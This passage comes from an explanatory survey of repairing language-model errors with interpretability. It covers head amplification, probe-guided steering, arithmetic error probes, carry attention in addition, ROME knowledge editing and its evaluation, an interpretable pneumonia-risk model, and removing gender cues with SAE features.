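Instead of using RASteer, one could amplify the heads that have the largest causal effect on the answer. Rai and colleagues tested this, using activation patching to rank the heads. They copied in one head's activation at a time from a prompt that needed a different number of parentheses, and ranked the head higher the more this lowered the probability of the right answer or raised that of the wrong one.

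In models with more than a billion parameters, amplifying the top heads from this ranking worked about as well as RASteer. In the smaller models, it mostly failed with four parentheses, and amplifying more heads sometimes lowered accuracy.

They investigated the failure in GPT-2 Medium, which scored about 100% with RASteer's top ten heads amplified. When they also amplified five heads that patching had identified at earlier tokens in the prompt, accuracy fell to 4%. When they added ten such heads instead of five, it fell to nearly zero.

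The likely reason is that the two groups of heads have different functions. RASteer's heads write to the residual stream at the last token, where the model produces its answer. Their output already points toward the right token, so amplifying it raises that token's score. A head that acts at an earlier token affects the answer only indirectly, by gathering information that other heads must find and move to the last token. Those heads work with a signal of a particular strength, so amplifying it may distort how they process it.

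One way this could happen is through attention, because a head's weights depend exponentially on how well each token matches its query. If two tokens have matching scores of 2 and 1, the head divides its attention between them 73% to 27%. If an amplified signal doubles both scores, the split becomes 88% to 12%, and the head may take too little information from the second token. Rai and colleagues suggest this general kind of instability but did not trace it through the model. Amplifying five random heads would have helped show how much of the collapse was specific to the heads they added.

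Patching shows that the model depends on a head's normal output, but it does not show that increasing that output would help. A part can therefore be causally important and still be a poor place to intervene. Similarly, tracing where a fact is stored turned out to be a poor guide to where an edit would succeed.

Different repairs can also fix the same error, as they did with the comparison of 9.8 and 9.11. In Pythia 6.9B, RASteer and patching yielded two sets of four attention heads with no overlap, and amplifying either set was enough to raise accuracy to about 100%.

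### Steering only when an internal reading disagrees with the answer

RASteer amplifies the same heads on every input, including inputs the model would get right anyway. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) tested a more selective repair on a simple memory task. The prompt pairs several nouns with action words, continues with irrelevant text, and then asks for the action paired with one of the nouns. The pairs are chosen at random for each prompt, so the model can't have learned them in training.

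The researchers trained a probe to read the right action from the residual stream. Among models that made enough errors to measure, the probe was correct on about 32% of the questions the model got wrong, compared with 12.5% for picking one of the prompt's eight actions at random. They call the errors where the probe was correct "legible failures" because the right answer is readable inside the model even though the model gives a different one. When they kept the list of pairs the same and asked about another noun, the probe's reading changed to match, so it wasn't just detecting which actions appeared in the prompt.

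To repair an error, they compare the model's answer e with the probe's reading c. If the two agree, they leave the model alone. If not, they change the residual stream h at the last token:

h' = h + α × ‖h‖ × (μ_c − μ_e) / ‖μ_c − μ_e‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, and μ_c and μ_e are the average residual streams for the two actions in the training examples. With α = 0.5 and an h of length 10, this adds a vector of length 5 that points from the average for the model's answer toward the average for the probe's answer. The method doesn't require the correct answer.

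Accuracy increased by an average of 16.8 percentage points across eight models, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.6 to 28.0. The last column of the table shows the results of a check in which the researchers steered toward the true answer instead of the probe's reading.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors fixed | Correct answers kept | Errors fixed using the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
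| Pythia 1.4B | 32.3% | 75.2% | 67% | 93% | 94% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32.3% | 69.3% | 65% | 79% | 88% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 48.7% | 76.0% | 63% | 89% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.0% | 47.2% | 29% | 79% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 32.0% | 41.5% | 31% | 64% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 24.7% | 28.7% | 10% | 86% | 18% |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 88.7% | 90.7% | 38% | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 89.0% | 89.7% | 52% | 94% | 100% |

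Steering by the same amount in a random direction fixed only 2% to 18% of errors, so the direction mattered. But the repair also broke some correct answers, because the probe was sometimes wrong about them. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, which originally got 32 out of 100 questions right, only 64% of the correct answers stayed correct. The repair broke about 12 of them and fixed about 21 other answers. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful the new errors are compared with the old ones.

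The last column helps explain why the method failed in some models. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, steering toward the true answer fixed 94% of errors, so the weak point was the probe. For DeepSeek-Coder, it fixed only 18%, so even a perfect probe would have helped little at that location.

Ravulapalli and colleagues also tried putting the probe's reading into the prompt, right before the question. This raised accuracy by an average of 20.5 points across six models. In DeepSeek-Coder it added 40.7 points, where steering had added only 4 points. The two experiments used different numbers of pairs and different filler text, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that DeepSeek-Coder could use the probe's reading, and that the residual stream at that layer was the wrong place to supply it.

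These results may not extend far beyond the task. Every answer is a single token, and the researchers chose the layer separately for each model. When they used a fixed layer on four smaller models outside the Pythia family, steering fixed at most 19% of errors. The probe did little better than chance when a later instruction in the prompt changed one of the pairs. The researchers also cite two other studies from 2026, one on hallucinations and one on a clinical task, in which similar interventions failed to correct errors that probes had detected.

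### Detecting an addition error and asking again

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, found a similar gap between what a model's activations contain and what it answers. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, sums of two three-digit numbers. One probe read the first digit of the answer the model was about to give, and another read the first digit of the correct answer. Both were over 90% accurate in the late layers. When the two probes disagree, the model's answer is probably wrong. Most of the error detectors they built from such probes were right more than 90% of the time, on data where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

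Sun and colleagues tested whether the second probe might be doing the addition itself. At layer 5, other probes could already read the digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, so a probe that could add should have been able to work out the sum there. But the correct sum became readable only in much later layers. The researchers conclude that the probes probably pick up partial, noisy information about the sum, not a clean copy of the right answer.

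The detectors, trained only on bare sums, also reached about 85% accuracy on the steps of GSM8K word problems. This looks much better than CRV's transfer from arithmetic to GSM8K, but Sun and colleagues' test was easier because they used only problems that require only addition and had the model write each step as an equation.

They used detection to correct errors without changing anything inside the model. When the detector flagged a step, they added a short message, such as "That step looks suspicious. Let's re-do just this step:", and repeated the equation up to the equals sign. The model then calculated the step again. Among 685 steps, the detector flagged 178 that were wrong and 22 that were correct. The two best messages fixed 21 of the wrong steps (11.8%) and changed none of the correct ones. A more detailed message fixed 6.2% of the wrong steps.

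The detector was therefore much better at finding errors than the model was at fixing them, perhaps partly because the message only told the model that something was wrong. Ravulapalli and colleagues put the probe's answer in the prompt, but the probes for Gemma read only the first digit and so provided less information.

It is also unclear how much the detector contributed to the repairs. Asking again didn't change the correct steps, so a developer could have the model redo every step. This might fix at least as many errors, though it would use more computation. But 22 correct steps are too few to be sure that redoing every step wouldn't introduce new errors.

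### Directing attention to the carry

The methods described so far rely on some part of the model already having the right answer. Long addition is harder to repair because the information often doesn't reach the place where the model would use it. In *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) traced the problem to carries. A model writes its answer from left to right, so it has to work out whether a digit will receive a carry before it writes the digits to the right.

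Their example is 633331 + 266667. The first digits add up to 8, and the next four pairs each add up to 9, so a carry from the last pair would reach the first digit. The last pair is 1 + 7, which produces no carry, so the answer is 899998. If the last pair were 1 + 9, the answer would be 900000, so the first digit of the answer depends on the last digits of the problem.

Wang and colleagues used activation patching to find a few attention heads in Mistral 7B that transmit the carry. For the simplest carries, which come from the very next pair of digits, changing a single head's information could shift the probability of the answer by about 50 percentage points. Removing two such heads' attention to those digits lowered accuracy from 99% to 35%, while doing the same to random heads in the same layers left it at 97%. In Gemma 7B, this kind of intervention lowered accuracy from 99% to 1%. Nearly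 all the altered answers were what the model would get by adding each pair of digits and ignoring the carry. The diagnosis is convincing because the experiment removed the carry and left the rest of the addition intact.

The heads do much worse when a carry has to pass through several digit pairs. With a chain of two, the largest effect of any head was only about 2 percentage points. Wang and colleagues saw the heads' attention spread across the digits instead of concentrating on the pair where the carry begins.

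Their repair redirects that attention. For each digit of the answer, a program outside the model inspects the two numbers and works out whether a carry will arrive:

- If there is no carry, the program sets the selected heads' attention to the next pair of digits to zero.
- If there is a carry, the program finds the pair where it begins and increases the selected heads' attention to that pair.

With this help, Mistral's accuracy rose from 48% to 72% on 10-digit sums and from 3% to 38% on 20-digit sums, but stayed close to zero on 60-digit sums. The repair only addresses carries, and as sums get longer, most of Mistral's errors come from adding digits in the wrong columns. It isn't clear how well the method works in Llama 2 7B, because one table shows accuracy on 10-digit sums rising from 4.1% to 15.5% and another shows it rising from 0.04% to 3.73%.

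This is good evidence about why the model fails, but not a practical way to make the model add correctly. The outside program has to work out every carry first, which is the hardest part of the problem, and a program that can do that could easily finish the sum. Wang and colleagues write that they wanted to see how far they could restore the model's mechanism without training, not to build an accurate calculator.

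They also fine-tuned a different model, Gemma 2 2B, on sums that included many long chains of carries. They trained all of its weights, not just the heads they had located. The model kept its original mechanism for short chains and developed a new one for longer chains. One head, which they call the detection head, seems to collect information about whether pairs of digits produce a carry. Another, the target head, uses this information to attend to the digit where the carry begins. This is roughly what the outside program did for Mistral.

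Ablation supports this account. In a model trained on chains of up to ten pairs, silencing the detection head disrupted the target head's attention and lowered accuracy on chains of four from 99.7% to 55%. Silencing random heads left that accuracy at 99%, and accuracy on single carries stayed at 100% in both cases. Fine-tuning had added a step that scaling the model's existing heads could not provide, but accuracy still dropped sharply on chains longer than those in the training data.

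## Correcting stored facts by editing weights

Some errors come from incorrect or outdated facts a model has learned, such as a wrong birthplace or the name of a president who has since left office. Changing the weights is a better remedy for these than steering, because the change stays in place. With steering, someone would have to recognize every question that involves the fact and intervene each time.

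*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method for correcting stored facts. It locates facts with causal tracing and rewrites them with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Later work found that causal tracing poorly predicts where an edit will succeed, and that the edits do much worse in realistic tests than in the original ones.

### Tracing where a model recalls a fact

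Causal tracing is a kind of activation patching that starts by damaging the input. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", it works as follows:

1. The model reads the prompt and predicts "Seattle", and the researcher stores its activations.
2. The researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before they enter the first layer. The model loses information about the subject, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
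3. The model reads the noisy prompt again, but the researcher restores the original activation at one layer and one token.

The effect of the restored activation is

P("Seattle" with noise and one activation restored) − P("Seattle" with noise)

Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single layer 15 activation at the last token of the subject's name, well before the model has to answer, brought back 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the feed-forward output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention output. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

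This led to the hypothesis that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve properties of the subject when they process the last token of its name, and that attention heads in later layers then copy this information to the end of the prompt.

### Writing a new value into a layer

ROME changes one matrix in one feed-forward layer. The matrix, W, converts the activations of the layer's neurons into the layer's output. Meng and colleagues treat the activations as a key k, which identifies the subject, and the output Wk as the value stored under that key. To replace a fact, they change W so that the same key retrieves a new value v:

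W' = W + L(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where L = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

- The key k is an average. The researchers put the subject's name after 50 short random texts and average the neuron activations at the last token of the name.
- They find the value v by optimization. They search for an output that makes the model give the new answer but leaves its predictions after "[subject] is a" nearly unchanged.
- The matrix C describes the keys that the layer normally receives, which they estimate from Wikipedia text. It directs the change away from common keys.

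L is the difference between the new and old values, scaled so that W'k equals v exactly. In a small example, let C be the identity matrix, which has no effect, and let

W = [[2, 0], [0, 1]], k = (1, 0), v = (3, 1)

- The old value is Wk = (2, 0), so v − Wk = (1, 1).
- The denominator is 1, so L = (1, 1).
- The edit adds [[1, 0], [1, 0]] to W, which gives W' = [[3, 0], [1, 1]].

The key (1, 0) now retrieves (3, 1), as intended. The key (0, 1) is at right angles to k and still retrieves (0, 1). But the key (0.6, 0.8) now retrieves (1.8, 1.4) instead of (1.2, 0.8), a shift of (0.6, 0.6). An edit therefore disturbs other facts to the extent that their keys overlap with the edited one.

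The added matrix has rank one, meaning it is the product of one column and one row. This structure can also show that a model has been edited. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses it to identify which layer was changed.

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to insert into a model. Inserting falsehoods may seem an odd test of a repair, but it makes the test harder, because the unedited model usually rates the true answer as more probable. These are the results for 7,500 of the statements in GPT-2 XL:

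| Method | New answer beats old | Same for paraphrases | Similar subjects keep old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Both kinds of fine-tuning inserted the fact, but one also changed the answers for many similar subjects, and the other often failed on paraphrases. ROME largely avoided both problems. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL to give the physicist Pierre Curie's field as medicine, the model wrote that Curie had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister. It still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy, as it had before the edit.

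However, the measure is lenient because an edit counts as successful if the new answer is merely more probable than the old one. The edits also work in only one direction. Changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" doesn't change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is".

### Edits that work where tracing found nothing

By default, ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters. That choice is based on tracing results averaged over many facts. If tracing shows where a model stores each fact, edits at layer 6 should work best for the facts that tracing locates there.

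In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, researchers at Google and the University of North Carolina tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They traced each fact, edited it at nine different layers, and measured how much of the possible improvement each edit achieved:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Here p is the probability of the new answer. An edit that raises it from 0.2 to 0.8 scores 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

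Tracing placed many facts outside the range of layers that researchers usually edit, for example at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but ROME could still change them. The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. At layer 6, scores were slightly lower for facts with stronger tracing effects (a correlation of −0.13), and in most layers the correlation was close to zero. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6% of the variation in rewrite scores. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

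These percentages could mislead, because there is little variation to explain when most edits score close to 100%. Much of the 94.7% is probably due to poor results at the last layer. But the researchers reached the same conclusion when they scored paraphrases and similar subjects instead, and when they used GPT-2 XL or a second set of facts, so the high scores can't fully explain it.

The researchers also tested whether tracing would better predict where to edit if the editing task were more like tracing. In some versions, they erased or strengthened a fact instead of replacing it. In another, they trained the model to give the right answer even with noise added to the subject, the same input tracing uses. Tracing was most informative in this last version with fine-tuning, but even then, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than choosing the layer from the tracing results.

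Their proposed explanation is that information about a subject builds up over many layers, so a strong enough edit in one layer can override what the others contribute.

Tracing still helped researchers decide what kind of place to edit. Its average result pointed to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME does work better than at other tokens. But the result for an individual fact didn't help them choose the layer. Some researchers now use ROME without tracing first. For example, *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests whether editing can change a model's moral judgments, applied ROME at a software library's default layer.

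### Editing the lookup instead of the output

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, but they found another way of locating facts that did help. Causal tracing ranks parts of a model by their effect on the final answer, which they argue favors parts that extract a fact and put it into the required form. Editing only those parts may leave the old fact in the model, and it could reappear when someone asks for it in a different format.

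They therefore looked for the layers that retrieve the fact. For 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football, they trained probes to read the athlete's sport from the activations at each layer. The probes' accuracy rose sharply over a few layers, which suggests that those layers add the information. CounterFact's answers don't fall into a few categories, so there they used a kind of patching that follows individual connections. They first found the parts of the model that write the answer directly, and then the feed-forward layers that contribute most through those parts.

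Instead of using ROME, they fine-tuned the selected layers and froze the rest of the model. Training balanced three aims, with weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃:

loss = λ₁ × (error on the new answers) + λ₂ × (error on other facts) + λ₃ × (error on general text)

The researchers trained the same number of parameters whether they chose lookup layers, traced parts or random parts, and they also tried training the whole model. They repeated the experiments on Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B.

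The methods differed most clearly on multiple-choice questions, a format the training had not used, after edits to the sports of 16 or 64 athletes. Models edited at the lookup layers chose the new sport more than 40 percentage points more often than models edited with the other approaches. On CounterFact, editing those layers also gave the best results on multiple-choice questions and paraphrases, and caused slightly fewer changes to similar facts.

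In another test, they retrained each edited model on the original sports of half of the athletes and tested it on the other half. Since one athlete's sport doesn't reveal another's, any recovery should come from knowledge that the edit had hidden but not removed. Models edited at traced parts recovered up to 63% of the lost accuracy, compared with about 20% for models edited at the lookup layers. Consistent with this, probes could still decode the original sport from the early layers almost every time after edits at traced parts.

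The advantage didn't appear in every test. When Guo and colleagues edited the model to treat every athlete in one sport as a golfer, most approaches did about equally well. The retraining test was informative for only one of their tasks, because in the others relearning was either too easy or too hard regardless of where they had edited.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested whether tracing a single fact predicts the best layer for editing it, and judged edits mostly by the probability of the new answer. Guo and colleagues chose one set of layers for a whole group of facts and checked for remnants of the old answer. An edit that overrides a fact without removing it can succeed by the first standard and fail by the second.

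The editing methods and models also differed, so the way of locating facts may not account for the whole gap. A direct comparison would use ROME to edit the lookup layers and, separately, other layers of the same model, then apply the multiple-choice and retraining tests to each. This would show whether the lookup layers are a better place to edit in general or only to fine-tune.

### Facts that should change and facts that shouldn't

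*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests whether editing one fact also updates the facts it implies. For example, if the footballer Lionel Messi moves from a club in Paris to one in Miami, he also plays in a different league and probably lives in a different country. Cohen, Biran and colleagues counted only edits that had succeeded and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Existing editing methods averaged between 38% and 66% accuracy across models.

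The averages combine results that vary widely by kind of question. Accuracy was at least 86.8% when the question used another name for the same subject, such as "Prince Roger Nelson" for the musician Prince, but much lower for other kinds of question. The table shows results for GPT-2 XL, including those for MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads each edit over several layers and can insert many facts at once.

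| Question after an edit | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| A logical consequence, such as a new sibling's own siblings | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| A further fact about the new answer, such as the sibling's profession | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| A question that reaches the subject indirectly, such as "the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records" | 37.7% | 39.1% |
| A fact about the subject that should not change, such as Prince's mother | 37.6% | 39.1% |

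The last row is the most worrying for a repair because correcting one fact about a person often breaks other facts about the same person. The original ROME test would have missed this because it measured damage only to *similar subjects*.

This may happen because ROME computes the key from the subject's name alone. "The mother of Prince" and "the sibling of Prince" therefore lead to nearly the same key, and the edit replaces the value retrieved for both. When ROME optimizes the new value v, it preserves only what the model predicts after "Prince is a".

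An edit can also fail to change facts that it implies. If someone edits a model to place Rome in France, a question about which country the Colosseum is in uses the key for the Colosseum, which the edit did not target. That key may overlap with the key for Rome, but how much depends on how similar the two vectors are, not on whether one fact implies the other. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) similarly proposes that correlations between internal representations are the main source of unintended changes.

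Cohen and colleagues also tried putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", instead of editing the weights. This simple method beat ROME by an average of more than 10 points in GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, and by 29 points in LLaMA 7B. These models were more likely to decline to answer when the prompt method failed, and more likely to give a wrong answer or unrelated text when ROME failed. But the prompt method requires someone to supply the fact with every relevant question, which editing the weights was supposed to avoid.

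### How realistic testing lowers the scores

Most of these studies inserted false facts. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, instead tried to correct wrong answers that models had given. They compiled 19,249 questions from three existing collections and tested six editing methods, making one edit at a time. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the edited models gave the right answer 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% reported in earlier studies.

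Harder questions were not the main reason. When Yang and colleagues scored the same edits in the way earlier studies had, the average was again about 96%. They identified four differences in the testing procedure:

- Earlier tests used the same bare question for editing and testing, while users may surround a question with instructions or other text.
- They supplied the correct answer's earlier tokens while the model was producing the later ones, a practice known as teacher forcing. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model starts with another name, the test inserts "Horacio" anyway, which makes "Coppola" much easier to predict.
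- They cut off the output at the length of the correct answer.
- They gave partial credit for matching some of the tokens.

Teacher forcing and cutting off the output at the right length inflated the scores most. With bare questions in Llama 3 8B, ROME scored 95.4% with the cutoff, but 47.8% when the model's output ended on its own. Edited models often gave the right answer and then kept generating text. One kept repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", and another followed "April 1st" with the false statement that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

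A developer may find such an answer easy to clean up, so an edit can have inserted the fact even when the score is lower. The lower score still means that the edit harmed the model's ability to use the fact in an ordinary answer, which earlier tests could not detect.

The tests also included a simpler remedy, a fine-tuning method called FT-M. In Llama 2, FT-M corrected the answers to 61.1% of the questions and ROME corrected 58.5%. In Mistral 7B the two were almost equal, at 56.2% and 55.5%, and in Llama 3 ROME was ahead, 69.1% to 56.0%. When the researchers rephrased the questions, FT-M did at least as well as ROME in all three models. ROME's clear advantage over fine-tuning in the original experiments therefore didn't carry over to these models and this version of fine-tuning.

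### Damage from many edits

Keeping a model up to date would require many corrections. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) inserted CounterFact statements into GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one after another. They regularly tested the models on earlier edits and on general language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive.

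With ROME, new edits at first succeeded almost every time, but they increasingly changed similar facts too, and the model gradually lost earlier edits. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, it abruptly lost nearly all of the inserted facts and could no longer do the language tasks. With MEMIT, GPT-J collapsed later, after about 1,400 edits.

Gupta and colleagues attribute the gradual phase to drift. Each edit moves one layer's weights further from their original values while the rest of the model stays the same, until later layers can no longer use that layer's output.

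The sudden collapse in ROME had a different cause. The researchers traced it to individual edits that could disable the model even when made first. On average, such an edit moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as a normal one. No MEMIT edit disabled the model on its own.

A software flaw may explain these extreme edits. Yang and colleagues used a revised version called R-ROME because the original code computed keys inconsistently. The formula for L divides by (C⁻¹k)ᵀk, which is always positive if both k's are the same. If the code uses two different versions of k, this divisor can be close to zero, which produces an enormous change.

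Correcting the keys did not make long series of edits safe, however. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 corrections in a row and then tested how many of them the model still answered correctly:

| Model | R-ROME | MEMIT | FT-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.1% | 0.2% | 45.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 22.9% |

FT-M looks much better here, but it preserved unrelated knowledge in only 0.4% to 20.4% of tests, depending on the model. GRACE, which stores edits in a separate module, preserved all the unrelated knowledge but got only about 2% of the corrections right. Making all 1,000 edits in a single batch helped MEMIT, but no method tested in batches reached 30% on Llama 3.

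### Protecting other facts during an edit

More recent methods tend to address one of these limits at a time. AlphaEdit (2025), which Yang and colleagues cite as an attempt to reduce side effects, restricts edits to a null space, meaning the directions at right angles to all the keys that an edit should leave alone.

The earlier example shows how such a restriction works. ROME's edit shifted the value for the key (0.6, 0.8). To protect that key, the row in the added matrix has to be at right angles to it, as (0.8, −0.6) is. With this row, the edit that still gives (1, 0) its new value produces

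W' = [[3, −0.75], [1, 0.25]]

The key (0.6, 0.8) again retrieves (1.2, 0.8), as it did before the edit. But (0, 1), which the original edit didn't affect, now retrieves (−0.75, 0.25) instead of (0, 1). With only two dimensions, protecting one key changes what another retrieves. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, so developers can protect more keys, but each additional independent key they protect leaves fewer directions for the edit.

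The restriction also can't separate two facts that share a key. This is a problem when someone wants to correct several facts about the same person, because one matrix can't return two different values for the same key. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) cites newer methods that include MEMIT-Merge, which deals with this conflict, and ChainEdit, which uses logical rules to extend an edit to implied facts. Protecting other keys can't extend an edit to implied facts either, since the Colosseum's country will change only if an edit also reaches the key for the Colosseum.

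## Removing the cues behind biased or spurious decisions

When a model relies on a cue it shouldn't use, the error affects many decisions rather than a single fact, such as a person's birthplace. Some of these cues are unfair, such as an applicant's race. Others are spurious, meaning they correlate with the right answer in the training data but not where people will use the model.

Repairing such a model raises two difficulties that didn't come up with stored facts. The developer may not know which cue is at fault, and removing the cue may not help if the model can infer it from other evidence. For example, a resume without a name may still reveal the applicant's race by mentioning a historically Black college.

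### A pneumonia model that linked asthma to lower risk

In the mid-1990s, a research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One model consisted of readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that this pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) adds that people with asthma also often seek care sooner. A hospital that followed the rule might have sent patients with asthma home without the treatment that had made their risk low.

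The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, which had probably learned the same pattern. The researchers knew how to correct it, for instance by leaving asthma out of the data, but they decided not to use the networks on patients because they couldn't tell what else might need correcting. For example, if pregnant women also received especially intensive care, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

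Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used data on 14,199 of these patients to train a model that people can read term by term:

risk score = baseline + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Each function fⱼ gives the contribution of one attribute, such as age, and can be drawn as a graph. The functions fⱼₖ cover pairs of attributes. The model has 46 single terms and ten pairs, and it was slightly more accurate than the other methods they tried, with an AUROC of 0.857 compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The score converts to a probability of death:

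probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The new model also learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, but the error is confined to the asthma term, which is shown as a single graph. A doctor can set this term to zero or redraw the graph so that asthma raises the risk. Suppose a patient with asthma has a score of −2.2, including −0.3 from the asthma term, and therefore a 10% risk of death. Setting the term to zero raises the score to −1.9 and the risk to 13%. Changing it to +0.3 raises the score to −1.6 and the risk to 17%.

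The graphs also revealed two suspicious terms that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more intensive care. Finding these cues didn't require knowing about them in advance, but someone with medical knowledge had to notice that their apparent effect on risk made no sense.

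Ordinary test data can't confirm this kind of repair. The patients in the test data received the same care as those in the training data, so the asthma pattern makes the model's predictions more accurate. Whether the asthma term is an error depends on how the model is used. In a talk, Caruana (2022) called the model good for a health insurer but not for decisions about treatment.

He also advised developers to keep a suspicious attribute in the model during training and edit its term afterwards. A likely reason is that attributes overlap. If the data omitted asthma, training could assign part of its effect to a recorded attribute such as wheezing, and the error would be harder to find and remove. Keeping asthma should concentrate the effect in the asthma term, although related terms may still absorb some of it.

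### Removing gender from a classifier of professions

A neural network has no separate term for each attribute. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tried to approximate such terms with SAE features, using a method called Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT).

They tested it on a classifier that reads a short biography and decides whether the person is a professor or a nurse. The classifier was built on Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could get every training example right by using gender alone. The repair went as follows:

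1. The researchers used attribution to find the features that contributed most to the classifier's decisions. Instead of relying on one gradient, they combined gradients at ten points between each feature's real activation and zero, which gives a better estimate when the gradient changes along the way. This left 67 features.
2. They inspected each feature by looking at the texts that activated it most and the tokens whose probabilities changed most without it. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to the profession, including features that promote female-associated words in biographies of women.
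3. They set those 55 features to zero.
4. In one version, they then trained the classifier further on the same biased data.

The test data contained equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the table, the gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, with "professor" counting as male and "nurse" as female. A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50% in that column. The last row shows a classifier trained on balanced data as the ideal comparison.

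| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Ablated, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Because the four groups are the same size, the first two columns imply that the original classifier labeled about 99% of the male professors and female nurses correctly, but only about 25% of the female professors and male nurses. After ablation and retraining, these figures were about 95% and 91%, so the classifier still relied on gender a little.

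Human judgment worked at least as well as using the balanced data to select features. When Marks and colleagues used that data to pick the 55 features with the largest effect on gender, overall accuracy was the same 88.5%, but accuracy in the worst group was only 62.9%. The repair also depended on using features rather than neurons. They tried to apply SHIFT to neurons but gave up because they could interpret hardly any of them, and using the balanced data to choose 55 neurons raised accuracy only to 75.5%.

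Retraining tested whether the classifier could still infer gender from the remaining features. Using gender still helped on the training data, so if those features had made gender easy to detect, the classifier should have started relying on it again. Instead, its gender score fell slightly, from 54% to 52%. This is good evidence, but only for one small model and one pair of professions. A larger model may represent gender in more ways. The SAEs also failed to reconstruct 1% to 15% of the variation in Pythia-70M's activations, and nobody could inspect that part.

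Marks and colleagues write that SHIFT can remove a cue without anyone knowing beforehand what it is. The procedure uses no gender labels, but the researchers had built the gender cue into the data themselves, so they knew what to look for when they judged the features. In a stricter test, people who don't know which cue is in the data would judge the features, including some whose relevance is debatable. A feature for hospitals, for example, is legitimate evidence that someone is a nurse, but it could mislead the classifier about a professor of medicine.

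### Race and gender in hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) knew the cues from the start, but removing them reliably was difficult. They gave language models pairs of resumes that differed only in the applicant's name and pronouns, and asked whether to interview each applicant. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between the two groups.

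Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination. These seemed to work when the prompt was simple, as the open-weight models showed less than 2 percentage points of racial bias. The researchers then added realistic details, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the bias in Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed biases of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer with only "Yes" or "No".

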